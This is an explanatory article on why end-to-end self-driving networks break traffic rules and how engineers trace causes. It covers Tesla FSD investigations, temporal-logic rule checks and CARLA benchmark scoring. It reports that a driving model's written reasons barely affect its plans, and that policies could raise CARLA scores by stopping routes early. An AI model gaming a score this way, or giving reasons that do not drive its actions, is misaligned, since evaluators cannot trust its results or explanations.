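# Why end-to-end driving policies break traffic rules, and how to find the cause when the network shows no intermediate steps

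## What an end-to-end driving policy is and what it leaves out of the record

An end-to-end driving policy is one trained network that maps sensor input to a driving plan, or straight to steering and braking. The input is mostly camera images, plus the car's speed, recent motion and route command, which engineers call ego status. The plan is the path and speed the network outputs for the next few seconds, and a controller carries it out. The older design, the modular pipeline, uses a chain of separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. Tesla and the British company Wayve run end-to-end policies on public streets.

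Both kinds of car sometimes break traffic rules, but they differ in how much an engineer can learn from the logs afterwards. An ordinary approach to a red light shows the difference.

### A red light in a modular pipeline

Apollo and Autoware are open-source driving systems with public documentation of how they handle traffic lights. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes an older release, in which the software checks a detailed map for a light ahead, takes the light's four corner points from the map and projects them into the camera image. The projected position can be well off, so a detection network searches a larger area around it for the real light. If the network finds none, the software marks the light "unknown". Otherwise a second network computes probabilities for red, yellow, green and black, and the software picks the most probable one. If that probability is too low, the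 software also labels the light "black". Finally, the software checks the colour against the preceding moments. Yellow should never directly follow red, so the software changes such a yellow back to red.

The light also has to be the one for this car's lane. In Autoware's *Traffic Light*, the planner looks up the light and stop line for the car's route in the map. It uses the most reliable recognition result and sets a stop point unless that result is green or a matching arrow. The controller then brakes towards the stop point.

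Each step in a modular driving system passes a message to the next, and the car can store these messages. For example, *TrafficLightElement*, a message format in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for connecting such programs, has fields for a light's colour, its shape (a circle or one of several arrows), whether it is flashing, and the detector's confidence from 0 to 1. After a violation, an engineer reads the stored messages in order to find the first one that is wrong.

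| Step | Entry in the log | Fault that the entry exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Light detected | A box around the light, or "unknown" | The detector missed a light that the camera image shows |
| Colour read | A colour and a confidence | The log has green where the image has red |
| Light assigned to the lane | The light and stop line for the route | The planner used the neighbouring lane's signal |
| Stop planned | A stop point | The log has red for the right lane, but no stop point |
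| Brakes applied | Brake command and measured speed | The stop point was correct and the car rolled past it |

Some faults are in the software's written rules. Autoware's planner lets the car pass if it has never received a traffic signal, but stops the car if a signal arrived and then timed out. According to the mapping guidelines in Autoware's *category traffic light*, the map-based detector skips any light whose map entry lacks a subtype tag. Together, these rules suggest that one missing tag could send a car through a red light even with every program running as designed. An engineer could still trace the fault to the missing tag using the log and the map.

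A modular pipeline can drive badly even if it keeps good records. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, a small error that can lead to a wrong path and possibly a collision. But the error appears in the pipeline's record, and *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) describes the ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the modular design.

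### The same light in an end-to-end policy

When an end-to-end policy drives through the same junction, the log holds the camera frames, the ego status, the plan and the control commands. A person can see a red light in the frames, but the plan crosses the stop line without slowing. The network's activations, the numbers it computes internally between input and plan, have no labels such as "light" or "lane".

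Four of the five rows in the table above therefore no longer have an entry in the log. The network may have missed the light, got its colour wrong or applied another lane's green. It may also have detected everything correctly but based its plan more on the car's recent speed than on what it had detected. The log looks the same in all of these cases. The last row is the only one an engineer can still check, by comparing the plan with what the brakes did.

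*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the NVIDIA steering network that started the modern line of work, and notes that no clean break exists between the parts that extract features and the parts that act as controller. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) reports that end-to-end designs have removed the interfaces where engineers used to test single modules, and that developers now debug through rounds of new data and retraining "guided mainly by best guesses".

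### Why developers chose it anyway

Bojarski and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-picked features, such as lane markings and guard rails, and the many "if, then, else" rules that depend on them. They argued that a network which optimises all processing steps together will eventually perform better than one tuned to intermediate criteria, such as lane detection, that people choose because they are easy to interpret. Later writers add that pipelines lose information between modules. Kapse notes that a detector typically passes on a box and a class label but drops the surrounding context, which the planner could have used. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also complain that engineers tune perception modules to detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

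Tesla argues for end-to-end driving on the grounds that driving requires judgement. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's driving software. He gives the example of a car that must either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, and argues that such trade-offs are hard to write as code but that a network can learn them from human driving. This is a fair point, but it also shows why diagnosis gets hard, because a car in the oncoming lane might be making a mistake or reproducing a choice in its training data. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by the blogger qwagrox, quotes Elluswamy's concession that modular systems "may be easier to develop and debug in the beginning".

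### From a steering network to models that write reasons

End-to-end driving is older than deep learning. In 1989 a small network, ALVINN, steered a vehicle using a 30 by 32 unit camera image and a laser range finder. NVIDIA's 2016 network did the same job with far more data and computing power. It had about 250,000 parameters and learned from about 72 hours of human driving. On a typical drive in New Jersey it steered roughly 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. It did not control the brakes, so it was not responsible for stopping at red lights.

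From 2018, developers gave the network a command such as "turn left", because the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on the route. They also had the network output short trajectories instead of raw steering, since software can check trajectories against lanes and obstacles. In 2023, a system called UniAD trained detection, tracking, mapping and prediction together with planning in one network. "End-to-end" has since come to mean, as Guan and colleagues use it, that all the learned parts are trained together to improve the final plan, so an end-to-end network can still have internal structure.

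Current policies produce a plan in one of three main ways.

In **direct prediction**, the network outputs a single plan. In TCP, the model Mirzaie and Rosenhahn build on, one part of the network combines the camera image with speed and route and predicts the step from each future waypoint to the next. Adding up the steps gives the path. This approach has a weakness because traffic often allows several good plans. Where some drivers wait and others go, the network can output an average of the two.

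In **candidate scoring**, the network rates many possible plans and the car follows the highest-rated one. Hydra-MDP chooses from a fixed list of trajectories, while newer systems such as GTRS and iPad generate candidates for each scene. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a compact example with a single front camera, in which one part of the network proposes trajectories and another scores them. This design can leave a better record than direct prediction. If the car stores the candidates and their scores, an engineer can check whether they included a plan to stop that scored worse than the chosen one. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that in some scoring models, the score includes a separate estimate of traffic-light compliance.

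**Vision-language-action models** build on a language model and can output a written reason as well as a plan. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 outputs a reasoning trace, and a second network then generates a 6.4-second trajectory.

### How developers train and test a policy

Most policies learn by imitation: training adjusts the network until it reproduces what a human or expert driver did in recorded situations. For a planner that outputs waypoints, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn write the quantity to minimise as

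$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{w}_t - \tilde{\mathbf{w}}_t \rVert_1$$

where $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the network's waypoint at step $t$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_t$ is the expert's. Nothing in the formula concerns traffic lights. A network lowers this error at a red light by stopping where the expert stopped, and the error falls by the same amount whether the stop depended on the light or on the brake lights of the car in front. Researchers call reliance on such a companion of the true cause causal confusion.

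Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's example with a reward, such as one for making progress without collisions, and the policy improves by trial and error. This normally requires a simulator, and simulated traffic differs from real traffic. Offline reinforcement learning is a compromise that starts from real recordings but also scores plans the driver did not take, penalizing those that collide or run a red light.

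Tests of driving policies can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test scores plans on recorded scenes, usually by how far they are from what the human driver did, and the plan has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives on the road or in simulation, and its actions affect what it sees next. Researchers most often use the CARLA simulator for closed-loop tests, and Bench2Drive is a standard set of closed-loop scenarios and training data within CARLA. NAVSIM falls between the two kinds of test. It rates plans on real recordings for safety and progress, but the other road users do not react to the car.

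Open-loop scores are easy to produce and reproduce, but they are weak evidence of whether a policy obeys red lights. A car that has been slowing for two seconds will probably keep slowing, so a network can match the human driver closely from ego status alone. Guan and colleagues warn that open-loop tests may reward this shortcut. These tests also cannot show whether a policy recovers from its own small errors.

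### Readable outputs that the plan need not follow

NVIDIA's 2016 end-to-end driving network has no intermediate outputs, but many later networks do, even though end-to-end driving is often described as having none. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn blame "the absence of intermediate outputs" for the difficulty of tracing errors, yet the TCP model in their own work learns extra predictions during training, including one of expected future return, which can hint at upcoming hazards. Other policies learn to output detected objects, depth or future occupancy of the road. An extra output of this kind, trained alongside the plan, is called an auxiliary head.

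Guan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of auxiliary output. Some, like Gagvani and colleagues' depth head, serve only as a training signal, and the deployed car produces just the plan. Others remain visible while the car drives, so an engineer can log them.

Even a visible output may reveal little about the plan. In a pipeline, the planner receives the detected colour as input, so a change in the colour changes the plan. An auxiliary head usually branches off from shared features, with one branch computing "the light is red" and another computing the path. Training rewards each branch for its own accuracy, so the path need not change when the light's label does. A log can therefore contain a correct "red" next to a plan that runs the light, which does show that the information was somewhere in the network.

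In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap in Alpamayo-1.5, using stationary obstacles instead of traffic lights. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for an obstacle in the car's lane. A linear decoder applied to the model's internal visual data could tell the two apart almost perfectly (0.998, where 1 is perfect). Yet 58.1% of the planned trajectories ran into the obstacle's footprint. At close range, most plans included braking, but too late. In a separate test on real driving clips, removing the record of the car's past motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras.

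The written reasons had even less effect. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle from parallel to the lane to broadside, the share of reasoning traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so they treat this result as supporting evidence only.

Other work on written reasons agrees, though its methods are open to dispute. *More Than Meets the Eye* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) trained driving models with different inputs and training targets removed. Removing the reasoning barely changed the planning scores, but removing ego status and route information lowered them a lot. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a given model's plan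 depends on the content of its reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested this more directly by giving models contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had camera images or ego history.

Cercola and colleagues separate three causes of an unsafe plan, and the same distinction applies to red lights. The network may lack the evidence, the plan generator may be unable to produce the safe response, or the evidence may be present but have too little influence on the plan. In Alpamayo-1.5, they largely ruled out an inability to brake. When they steered the trajectory generator with the obstacle's exact position, without retraining the model, the share of trajectories that hit the obstacle's footprint fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. Each cause needs a different repair, but an ordinary log does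 not show which one occurred.

An investigator therefore has to produce by experiment the evidence that a pipeline would have logged. The investigator first confirms that the car broke a rule, then lists the possible causes. To narrow the list, the investigator tests the network from outside, such as by replaying the scene with the light changed, and runs tests on its activations. Finally, the investigator repairs the suspected cause and checks that the violation disappears.

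## Violations reported on public roads, and how little the reports say about cause

On 7 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla cars that broke traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is Tesla's driver-assistance software for city streets and highways. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.88 million vehicles and lists 58 reports. These include 14 crashes, none of them fatal, and ten of the crashes injured a total of 23 people.

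The case, PE25012, is a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA determines whether there is a defect worth pursuing. It covers every version of FSD, including the older "FSD (Beta)". Tesla moved city driving to an end-to-end network only in 2024, and the public documents do not give the software version for each incident. The system driving in a reported FSD incident therefore may not have been an end-to-end policy.

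### What the 58 reports describe

NHTSA used complaints from vehicle owners, crash reports that manufacturers must file, and news articles. It sorted most of the reports by what the car did.

| What the car did | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered a junction on red, failed to stop fully or stay stopped, or showed the wrong signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered an opposing lane, crossed a double yellow line, or tried to turn into a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
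| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane for through traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

NHTSA warns against adding the entries, which sum to 58, because some complaints alleged more than one kind of violation. The table includes 42 complaints, two fewer than the agency's total.

In all six crash reports in the red-light row, a Tesla entered the junction against the light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries.

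### Where the investigation stands

The number of reports had grown by December 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. These 80 reports may describe fewer than 80 incidents, since a complaint and a crash report can concern the same event. NHTSA says only that the reports "may relate" to the alleged defect.

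Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer but asked for more time four times. In the first of four NHTSA memos titled *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla explains that it had searched its files for words people might use to describe a traffic violation and still had 8,313 records to read by hand. Many of the search results were unrelated to violations, so 8,313 is not a count of violations. Tesla expected to read about 300 records a day, and then to prepare detailed answers for about ten incidents a week.

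In February, NHTSA gave Tesla extra time to convert vehicle-network, crash-recorder and video files into a readable format. In early March, it moved the deadline for Tesla's own tests and design changes to 13 April. The latest public step seems to be a memo in which NHTSA set 17 April 2026 as the final date for incident timelines and supporting data. There is no sign of a recall, a closure or a move to the next stage since then.

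In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a different FSD investigation, into crashes in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis. The electric-car news site Electrek reported at the time that the traffic-violation investigation was still running separately.

### Which causes the details fit

Some of the cars that crashed after running a red light appear to have stopped completely first, which makes it less likely that the network simply missed the light. The network may have detected the red light and then lost it, for instance because the signal hung too high for the camera to see from the stop line. It may have responded to a green arrow for the next lane, or to neighbouring cars that began to move. Many US states also allow drivers to turn right on red after stopping, and a network trained on their driving could learn to treat a red light a little like a stop sign. The car may even have stopped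 for a vehicle in front that then drove off, without ever responding to the light. A record of speed and braking would look much the same in all of these cases.

Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA learned of the pattern partly from the state's police and transportation authority, and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". The repetition suggests that something specific to the intersection contributed, such as the signal positions, the lane layout or a map error. But a busy intersection would also have more incidents than a quiet one even if the fault could occur anywhere.

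NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at Joppa, but does not describe the fix. Tesla could have corrected a map, retrained the network on recordings from the junction or added a special rule for it, and each of these would suggest a different cause. Joppa is still the most useful case in the document for finding a cause, because engineers can go back to the junction, or rebuild it in simulation, and change one thing at a time.

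Some drivers complained that the car failed to detect the signal and show its correct state on the screen. The network could have misread the colour or picked another lane's light. But the image on the screen may come from an auxiliary head, and the plan need not follow it. NHTSA also groups these complaints with those about cars that failed to stop or stay stopped, so the public count does not separate them. A complaint that the car drove on while the screen correctly showed red would narrow the causes more, because it would mean that the right colour had reached at least one output.

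The opposing-lane cases are more varied. When a car enters the oncoming lane while turning, the network may have detected the lanes incorrectly, or it may be imitating drivers who cut corners. A car that crosses a double yellow line on a straight road could be passing an obstacle, the kind of trade-off that Tesla wants its network to learn from people. When a car drives straight on from a turn-only lane, the network may have given the route command more weight than the arrow on the road. NHTSA's summary has too little detail on the individual scenes to show which of these explanations is correct.

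### Why the counts are not rates

We can't calculate how often FSD runs red lights from these numbers without knowing how many red lights the cars met, or at least how many miles they drove, with FSD switched on. The 58 reports for 2.88 million vehicles amount to roughly one per 50,000 vehicles, but this figure means very little. Some owners hardly use FSD, and most people whose car runs a light without hitting anything probably never write to the regulator. The reports also leave out violations that the software would have committed if the supervising driver hadn't braked in time. Some reports may be mistaken, because a driver can be wrong about whether FSD was on or what colour the light was.

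NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles travelled each month with and without FSD engaged, which are missing from the reports and needed to calculate a violation rate. Even then, the rate would only be an average over easy and hard miles, including motorway miles with few traffic lights.

Crash reports are more systematic than complaints because manufacturers are legally required to file them, but they also have gaps. An NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order covers crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The rule doesn't require manufacturers to report a car that runs a red light and hits nothing.

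Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit that August after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of those reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. In October, the agency demanded details in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Tesla had filed many of the late reports in a single batch, which can look like a sudden rise in crashes to anyone who sorts by filing date.

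The same caution applies to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), which reports a record 236 crashes with Tesla driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. The total would rise if more people used the software, even if the software drove no worse. It also includes crashes whether or not the car broke a traffic rule.

### A fatal stop-sign crash in New Jersey

On 6 July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey. It hit a Honda Civic that was turning left and killed the Civic's 82-year-old driver. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* matched the crash to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA, using the township, car model, month and a time within three minutes of the one police gave. In that report, Tesla marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

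Tesla has not made public whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, its more basic driver assistance. It redacted the software version, the description of the crash and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. Electrek argues that FSD is more likely because Autopilot does not respond to stop signs, while FSD is meant to. This argument is weak because a car on Autopilot would drive through a stop sign for that same reason, and Electrek itself has documented such cases. If Autopilot was on, the crash is not evidence of whether an end-to-end policy can handle a stop sign.

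The report also gives the speed before the crash as 4 mph. This would fit a car that slowed and rolled through the sign, but it fits poorly with a fatal impact that set off the Tesla's airbags. Electrek suspects the figure comes from an earlier moment.

Knowing that the system was "engaged" doesn't establish who was controlling the car's speed. In another fatal crash, a Model 3 hit a family's home in Texas. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The outlets disagree about the software here too, with Law360 calling it Autopilot and Electrek calling it FSD. Nobody outside Tesla can check for a similar override in Buena Vista without the car's data. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*,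 describe the same problem of redacted records in three other cases.

The Buena Vista crash is not among the 58 reports that opened PE25012, which included no deaths.

### Driverless Teslas in school zones

A newer complaint concerns Tesla's Robotaxis, which run an automated driving system and do not depend on a supervising driver as customers' cars do. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a file on 9 October for an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The file lists four incidents, three of them from videos on social media, and no crashes.

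NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate, and Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the deadline at around 21 January 2027. He also doubts that all 1,000 vehicles are in service, because observers counted only a few dozen active cars in June.

School-zone speed limits are harder to follow than red lights because they often apply only at certain hours or while a warning light flashes. A speeding car may have failed to detect the sign, detected it but failed to recognize that the lower limit was in effect, or matched the speed of the traffic around it. Video from outside the car can establish its speed and perhaps whether the warning light was flashing, but not which of these explains the speeding.

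### Violations by other kinds of system

Cars with more separate modules also break traffic rules. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, in late 2025 because its cars did not fully slow or stop for school buses. US drivers must generally stop for these buses while children get on or off. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own investigation some months later.

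Waymo's software also relies heavily on trained networks, so it is not a purely modular pipeline. But Waymo has described readable layers between its sensors and its plan, including detected objects and the road layout. Its engineers should therefore be able to check whether a car had detected the bus.

In 2022, Tesla recalled roughly 54,000 cars because FSD rolled through stop signs, according to Electrek's article on the Buena Vista crash. Tesla had deliberately written the rolling stop into the software as a function, so the cause was clear and Tesla could remove it by switching the function off. If a current FSD car rolls through a stop sign, it may have learned to do so from human drivers, and there may be no single function to switch off.

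Violations by end-to-end cars therefore don't always result from their design. The public numbers also don't show whether end-to-end cars break more rules than others, because the Waymo and Tesla cases involve different rules, roads and amounts of supervision.

### What a supervising driver can anticipate

Tesla classifies FSD as a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA's main question in PE25012 is whether FSD sometimes acts in a way that leaves even an attentive driver no fair chance to step in.

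A driver supervising the system can have very little time to intervene when the car approaches a red light. The distance a car needs to stop is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is its deceleration. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), that is about 67 metres with ordinary braking of 3 m/s² and about 29 metres with hard braking of 7 m/s². Until the car is 67 metres from the line, the driver has no reason to worry, because a normal stop would not have begun. Once it is closer than 29 metres, it can't stop before the line. The car travels between these two points in 1.9 seconds, during which the driver has to notice that it isn't slowing, decide that it won't, and press the brake. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to do this has 0.4 seconds to spare.

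A driver can avoid the problem by braking early at every red light, but this leaves the software little to do. A driver whose car has stopped correctly at the same junction a hundred times also has good reason to expect it to stop again.

A car that stops at a red light and then sets off while it is still red poses a different difficulty for the driver, who has just seen it stop correctly and may be looking at the cross traffic or the pedestrians. NHTSA also mentions cars that moved into an opposing lane with little notice. In those cases the driver has to correct the steering as well as the speed.

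A warning could give the driver time to react, but some owners complained that FSD gave none. The software can warn of a red light only if some part of it has detected that the light is red. A network that misses the light altogether can't provide a warning, even though the driver needs one most in that case. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long before each violation the first alert came, and whether an attentive driver could have prevented the outcome.

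A passenger in the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has no conventional steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator with which to correct the car's driving, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### What recorders store and what regulators can demand

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US rules do not require manufacturers to fit one, but specify what it must store if they do, including speed, accelerator position and brake use, traditionally for the five seconds before impact. A 2024 amendment extends this period to 20 seconds for future cars. The European Union requires recorders in all new cars and follows a similar United Nations standard, Regulation No. 160. China has required them in new passenger cars since 2022.

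These devices can show that a driver pressed the accelerator, as in the Texas crash. But they were designed for collisions, so a car that runs a red light without hitting anything will usually leave no recording. They also do not have to store what the software perceived or planned.

Further rules apply to cars that drive without constant supervision. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a log of when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. China has had its own standard for automated-driving data since the start of 2026, and it also covers some information about the car's surroundings. Neither applies to supervised systems such as FSD or requires a car to save its network's activations.

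A regulator with an open investigation can ask for much more than a recorder stores. For each crash, NHTSA told Tesla to provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and which movement and target lane the system planned. NHTSA also requested video, vehicle logs and recordings of the car's central screen. Tesla faces fines of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer, up to a maximum of about $139 million.

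This is close to asking for the log of a modular pipeline. Tesla can supply only the outputs that its software produced and the car saved.

The public may never see the answers, because manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. In the poor-visibility case, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla did so for an entire response. But Electrek reported that Tesla had removed the redactions from all 17 of its crash descriptions for automated driving, and that most of those crashes were not the system's fault.

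NHTSA itself may not get a full record of every incident in PE25012. The March 2026 extension allows Tesla to send a written account of any crash for which the agreed data are not available, and investigators may have little to check that account against.

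## Deciding whether a rule was broken

An investigator has to establish that a car ran a red light before asking why. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined" and points out that software can't check a rule until someone has written it in a formal language. That person has to decide which part of the car counts and at what moment. Two careful people can decide differently, so the same drive can be legal under one test and a violation under the other.

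### The red-light rule in words and in logic

In words, the core of the rule is that while the light for the car's lane and direction is red, the front of the car must not pass the stop line. To check this, a program needs two facts at every time step, for instance ten times a second: whether that light is red, and whether the front bumper is still before the line. If we call these facts "red" and "before", the rule becomes

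$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl((\text{red} \land \text{before}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{before}\bigr)$$

This formula uses temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every time step", $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next time step", $\land$ means "and", and the arrow means "if, then". So at every step, if the light is red and the car is before the line, the car must still be before the line one step later. A program checks the log and reports any step where this fails. A car that crossed on green and is still in the junction can't fail the test, because "before" is already false.

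Most of the work in deciding whether a car ran a red light is establishing when it crossed the stop line and what colour the light was at that moment. A simulator provides both exactly. For an end-to-end car on a real road, a person or a separate detector has to label the light's colour in the video, identify which light governs the lane, and locate the line. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), a car moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a log with coarse timing may not show whether the car crossed before or after the light changed.

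Whether crossing on yellow breaks the rule depends on whether the car could have stopped. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, bases its rule on the German traffic code, court decisions and advice from lawyers. The rule forbids crossing on red, and also on yellow if the car can stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². A checker should apply this condition at the moment the light turns yellow. A moving car that has reached the line can no longer stop before it, so a check at that point would excuse every car that crosses on yellow.

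Maierhofer and colleagues chose the 4 m/s² threshold for their tests, and such settings affect the violation counts. For stop signs, they require the car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line, where "still" means no faster than 0.1 m/s. On recordings from two real junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied, which they consider low because most of the vehicles never faced a stop sign. Violators typically rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it. A looser definition of "still" would have cleared some of these drivers.

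### Caught in the junction when the light turns red

Suppose a car 4.5 metres long drives at a steady 14 m/s. The light turns yellow, then red three seconds later. The junction extends from 5 to 30 metres beyond the stop line. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs $14^2/(2 \times 4) = 24.5$ metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The outcome depends on how far the car is from the line when the light turns yellow.

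| Event | 15 m from the line at yellow | 35 m from the line at yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Room to stop before the junction | 20 m, too little | 40 m, enough |
| Front passes the stop line | 1.1 s, yellow | 2.5 s, yellow |
| Rear passes the stop line | 1.4 s, yellow | 2.8 s, yellow |
| Whole car is inside the junction | 1.8 s, yellow | 3.2 s, red |
| Rear leaves the junction | 3.5 s, red | 5.0 s, red |

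In both cases the car crosses the line on yellow and is still in the junction on red. It passes the formula above because its front was already past the line when the light turned red. A crude test that flags any car in the junction on red would flag it in both cases.

Under the German yellow rule, the nearer car did nothing wrong and the farther one should have stopped. The CARLA simulator also penalises only the farther car, but for a different reason. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), CARLA penalises a car that has not fully driven into the junction when the light turns red, even if it has crossed the stop line. The farther car is fully in the junction 0.2 seconds too late. In many US states, a driver may enter on yellow at any point, so both cars would have entered legally.

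The choice of test also affects the search for a cause. An engineer who trusts the crude test would try to find out why the nearer car misread a red light, although that car has no fault. For the farther car, the useful question is why it didn't brake for the yellow.

### Exceptions and conflicts between rules

An exception goes into the "if" part of the formula, with a "not" (written $\lnot$) in front of it:

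$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl((\text{red} \land \text{before} \land \lnot\,\text{exception}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{before}\bigr)$$

In Germany, a green-arrow sign lets drivers turn right on red after stopping. For these turns, Maierhofer and colleagues apply their priority rule instead of their red-light rule. The priority rule tests whether the car endangers others, so a complete check must also test whether the car stopped first. In much of the United States, the same turn is legal unless a sign forbids it. Checking it requires data on which way the car was going, whether it came to a full stop, whether a sign banned the turn and whether anyone else had priority. If any of these is missing from the log, the program can't distinguish a legal turn from a violation.

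Emergency vehicles are another exception. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, distinguish an exception, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where a driver breaks it. Their formula requires a car at a red light either to stand at the stop line or to have crossed it with an emergency vehicle behind. For brevity, they leave out whether the siren or blue light was on, so the formula would also excuse a car that runs a red light in front of an ambulance that is not responding to an emergency. They tested the rule on simulated scenes that they edited by hand, because public datasets contain hardly any such cases. They also assumed that the system had correctly detected the emergency vehicle, which may be uncertain in a real incident.

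Directions from police officers are harder still, and Maierhofer and colleagues leave them out. A checker that uses only the traffic light's state will wrongly flag a car that an officer waved through on red. It will also miss the violation when a car drives through a green light despite an officer's raised hand, which is the more dangerous error. For now, a person has to watch the video to judge these cases, as well as those where workers direct traffic at roadworks.

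Sometimes a car can't obey every rule at once, for example when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane next to a solid centre line. Maierhofer and colleagues point to rulebooks, which rank the rules so that a planner can break a minor one to keep a major one. In a conflict, unlike an exception, the car did break a rule, though perhaps with good reason. An investigator should therefore record the violation and then check whether the reason justifies it. If the car could have waited behind the lorry without breaking any rule, there was no conflict.

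### What the benchmarks count

Benchmarks give researchers most of their violation counts, but they count and weigh violations in different ways. In CARLA, the log for each route lists every red light the car ran, with the position. The headline number is the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction penalty that starts at 1. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each red light multiplies the penalty by 0.70. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces this with

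$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight. The weight is 0.40 for a red light, 0.25 for a stop sign and 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian.

CARLA made the change because developers had found that a policy could raise its score by stopping early. Suppose a policy runs six red lights spread evenly along a route. Under the old rule, it scores 11.8 if it finishes the route but 17.2 if it parks halfway, after running three. Under the new rule, it scores higher by finishing, with 29.4 for the whole route and 22.7 for half. The policy behaves the same way at red lights in all four cases, but its score ranges from 11.8 to 29.4. Infraction counts are therefore a better way to compare red-light behaviour across versions. The official sample log for version 2.1 also disagrees with the formula, giving a penalty of 0.8 instead of 0.71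 to a route with one red-light infraction.

Bench2Drive keeps the older, multiplying penalty but applies it to short routes. CARLA's official routes run for 7 to 10 kilometres and include so many hazards that most systems score too low to compare. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes with one scenario each, and reports a success rate as well as the driving score. A car that completes its route but runs one red light gets 70 points, yet the route counts as a failure. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score of 88.11 and a success rate of 72.73% for its best model, BevAD-M. Red-light infractions, which the driving score does not show separately, occurred in 19% of the model's failed runs, or about 5% of all runs.

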